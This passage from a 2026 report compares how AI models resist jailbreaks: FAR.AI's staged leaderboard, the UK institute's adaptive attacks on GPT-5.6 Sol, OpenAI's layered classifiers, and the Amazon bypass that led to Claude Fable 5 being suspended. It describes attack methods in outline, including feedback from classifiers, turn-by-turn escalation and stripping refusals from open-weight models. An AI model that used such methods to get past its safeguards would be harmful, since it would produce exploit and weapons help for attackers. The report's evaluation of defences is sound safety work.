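The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, with 72 requests in each domain. Half asked for specialised technical information that has little legitimate use, and half were more general but plainly harmful. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested each attack in up to three stages:

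1. They tried it on eight requests in each domain. It advanced in a domain if it worked on at least half of them.
2. They tried it on 24 different requests in that domain, again requiring success on at least half.
3. They tried it on all 72 requests. If it worked on at least 75%, they counted it as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
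|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker systems. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert had not tailored the attacks to either model.

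The dollar figures estimate what an attacker would spend on random search using FAR.AI's toolkit. They leave out the work of building the toolkit, and a skilled attacker wouldn't search at random. They are therefore more useful for ranking systems than for predicting the cost of a real attack.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's public summary, overstates one result when it reports that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok in every domain tested. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it works in any one domain, and the expert-guided attacks produced none that worked on Grok 4.5 in biology. The same search had found ten biological jailbreaks for the earlier Grok 4.3, so SpaceXAI seems to have improved its defences in biology while leaving other areas exposed. In cybersecurity, the estimated cost of developing a jailbreak for Grok 4.5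 was $24.

#### How far to trust the counts

Three automated graders judged whether each answer complied, whether it addressed the request and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a success only if all three agreed. In a check against 600 human judgements, this method wrongly counted 2.3% of harmless answers as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes.

Because of those misses, a jailbreak that worked on 75% of requests would score only about 58% at the average error rates. A jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% bar. The true number of universal jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini is therefore probably higher than the table shows. The graders did not check whether the answers were correct, so the counts don't measure how much help an attacker would have received.

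None of the 1,000 random attacks worked on Claude or GPT, but the true share of working attacks could still be as high as about 0.3% (with 95% confidence). If the sample were representative of all 100 million combinations, as many as 300,000 of them could work. An attacker searching at random would need many tries to find one, which is why the estimated cost is high.

### Why the UK institute still broke GPT-5.6 Sol

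The UK institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two systems that had withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks. OpenAI reports that the institute tested the system's safeguards over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours, even though OpenAI improved the system in response to the testing. Some worked throughout long tasks in which the model used tools to find software flaws and develop ways to exploit them.

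The results are compatible because the institute's experts could adapt their attacks, while FAR.AI's were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise a prompt based on the model's response, since running them for every model and request would have been too expensive. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the leaderboard is not the hardest possible test.

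The institute also had far more information than an ordinary customer. OpenAI gave it the exact wording of the policy, the chain of thought of the model that monitors conversations, and immediate feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. If a prompt gets past two layers of defence and fails at a third, a tester who can see this needs to change only the part that the third layer caught, while an ordinary attacker sees only that the prompt failed.

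The tasks and timing differed too. FAR.AI asked for written answers in chat, whereas some of the institute's jailbreaks had to keep a model working through a long technical project. Before launch, OpenAI tried to fix the jailbreaks the institute had reported, so FAR.AI may have tested improved safeguards. The institute still expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

FAR.AI's $14,000 figure applies only to random search, so it does not contradict this. An expert who charged $300 an hour and found a jailbreak in ten hours would cost $3,000. Neither test measured how long such an expert would take with ordinary access, the case that most resembles a real attack.

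Tests of the previous model, GPT-5.5, also appeared to conflict. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, but the institute had developed one in six hours, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

#### Attacks that develop over a conversation

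Some of FAR.AI's attacks included a second message, but the researchers had written it before seeing the model's reply. A person can instead start with harmless questions and base each new message on the last answer. According to Kumari, Microsoft reported in 2024 that one such technique could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. That result is old, but it shows why testing single messages can miss weaknesses that appear over a longer conversation.

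Some tests come from companies that sell protection for AI systems and so have a commercial reason to publicise weaknesses. One is Cisco, whose researchers took part in the low-cost 2025 attacks described earlier. The results may well be right, but they need the same outside checking as a developer's claims about its own safeguards.

### Testing each layer of GPT-5.6

OpenAI also attacked its own system with automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The searches used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years. OpenAI then tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can each require hundreds of tool calls.

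With the blocking safeguards off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI made further changes.

This jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, as the first pair of figures shows. The disguises tested on Claude Opus 4, described earlier, reduced accuracy far more. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable. If that holds more widely, developers can't count on jailbroken models giving poor answers.

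The fall from 10.0% to zero applies only to the attack OpenAI already knew about. The UK institute kept finding new attacks, so the zero shows that the fix worked but doesn't measure the remaining risk.

When tested alone, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of prompts about severe biological misuse, slightly less often than GPT-5.5 at 95.8%. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-5.6* that the two models also did about equally well on OpenAI's standard jailbreak tests when these were run without the classifiers. The clear improvement was in over-refusal, with GPT-5.6 Sol refusing 1.1% of harmless requests about advanced biology, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.5.

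OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose the model mishandles 5.7% of severe biological requests and the monitors miss 5.2% of what they should catch. If those failures were independent, about 0.3% of the requests would get past both. OpenAI trained the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to make shared failures less likely. But the two figures come from different test sets, and an adaptive attacker searches for prompts on which both layers fail.

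### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The most consequential bypass so far led to one of the best-defended systems going offline. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in defensive cybersecurity, then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

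The US government learned of the report and imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from accessing them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

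The cyber classifier failed to block the request, as it should have. The model's refusal training did not stop it either, but that counts as a failure only if the policy required a refusal. Anthropic describes the behaviour as a borderline case within its classifiers' safety margin, which consists of requests that are probably harmless. On this account, the Amazon researchers got into the margin but did not reach the dangerous capabilities beyond it.

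#### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic argues that the technique gave an attacker nothing new. In its tests of other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the repair and considered both versions extremely strong.

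Thezvi reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. An attacker must complete many steps to cause severe harm, and finding a flaw is only one of them. Safeguards that prevent someone from combining the steps can therefore stop most of the danger while still letting defenders find and fix flaws.

There are also good reasons to take the bypass seriously. Anthropic had called these the strongest safeguards it had applied to a model, and the government knew of a way past them three days after release. The comparison with weaker models covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so it can't show that the technique would have failed on harder targets, where the model's greater ability would matter more. Most of the published evidence that the bypass was minor also comes from Anthropic, whose product was suspended.

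On balance, the evidence suggests that the classifier did fail, but it shows little resulting harm. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 at the end of June, and FAR.AI found none two weeks later. But the government had to act before much of this evidence existed.

#### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to this technique, not to cyber jailbreaks in general. The new classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

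If Thezvi is right, this kind of repair can make the underlying problem worse. When a classifier blocks harmless defensive work, anyone who still gets that work done has technically bypassed a safeguard. A classifier that could recognise the work as harmless would leave nothing to bypass. A wider safety margin keeps attackers further from dangerous capabilities, but it also creates more opportunities for bypasses that do little harm.

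### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

The Fable 5 case showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to tell a minor bypass from a dangerous one. Anthropic drew up its draft scale, described earlier, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that it is meant to help companies and governments discuss the risk from a bypass. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released Version 1.0 of its own framework for cyber jailbreaks. Kumari lists its four factors:

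- Capability gain: what the jailbreak lets the model do that its safeguards would otherwise prevent.
- Capability scope: how broad or powerful that capability is.
- Ease of deployment: how easily someone can use the jailbreak in practice.
- Ease of discovery: how easily other people can find and reproduce it.

The Amazon technique would score low on capability gain if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. It would also score low on scope because the known results involved finding flaws and one demonstration. It would score higher on discovery because commentators soon described the technique in public.

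Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak's rating can change even if the jailbreak does not. Capability gain falls as widely available tools improve, and ease of discovery rises when someone publishes the technique. An early rating may therefore be too high on the first factor and too low on the second.

The framework helps a developer decide what to fix first, but it does not measure how secure a system is. A system with one severe jailbreak could be in more danger than a system with fifty minor ones. The Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and is accepting comments until 21 December 2026.

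### Open-weight models

Commercial services can add classifiers, ban accounts and fix their safeguards after an attack, but none of these measures protects a model that people have downloaded and run themselves.

The remaining safeguard is refusal training, which anyone with the model's parameters can undo, as the experiments on the refusal direction showed. Undoing it leaves the dangerous knowledge from pretraining in the model. The UK AI Security Institute says that basic techniques can remove trained refusal cheaply. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.

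To build their test, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI needed a model that would write forbidden requests and answer them, so they used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. They used three other open-weight models to rate the requests, because commercial models often refused.

Removing dangerous material from a model's training data could give more lasting protection, since a model can't reveal what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* tested this approach with text about biological weapons. The institute sees early evidence that it can keep a model from learning harmful skills while preserving useful ones, but is unsure how precise or effective it will be in practice.

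Strong safeguards on commercial systems can still delay misuse. The institute cited outside data suggesting that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in late 2025. If a dangerous capability first appears in a well-protected commercial system, defenders may have about that long to prepare before an open-weight model offers it without effective safeguards. They would have less time if another company offered the same capability with weak protection, which the results for Grok and Gemini suggest could happen.

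### Results by effort and access

The table compares the main tests. "Whole system" means that the attacker faced the model together with its other safeguards.

| Test | Attacker effort | Access | Category | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, earlier system | 10 minutes of expert work | Arranged with the developer | Biological misuse | Universal jailbreak, using a public vulnerability | Whole system |
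| UK AI Security Institute, system released six months later | Over 7 hours of expert work | Arranged with the developer | Biological misuse | New universal jailbreak | Whole system |
| UK institute on GPT-5.5, reported by The Decoder | 6 hours | Arranged with the developer | Cyber | Universal jailbreak | Whole system |
| UK institute on GPT-5.6 Sol, reported by OpenAI | Often a matter of hours | Policy wording, monitor's reasoning and classifier labels | Cyber | Universal jailbreaks in every round | Whole system |
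| Timm and colleagues on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks, none adaptive | Ordinary programming interface | Five domains | 448 and 249 universal jailbreaks in total | Whole system |
| Timm and colleagues on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | The same 1,500 attacks | Ordinary programming interface | Five domains | No universal jailbreak | Whole system |
| Amazon on Claude Fable 5, reported by Anthropic | Not stated by Anthropic | Not stated by Anthropic | Cyber | Narrow bypass; new classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases | Whole system |
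| OpenAI's automated attack on GPT-5.6 Sol | Over 700,000 hours of chip time | Internal | Cyber | Best attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, then 0% after repairs | Whole system |
| OpenAI's biology test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Prepared prompts | Internal | Severe biological misuse | 94.3% of responses safe | Trained model alone |
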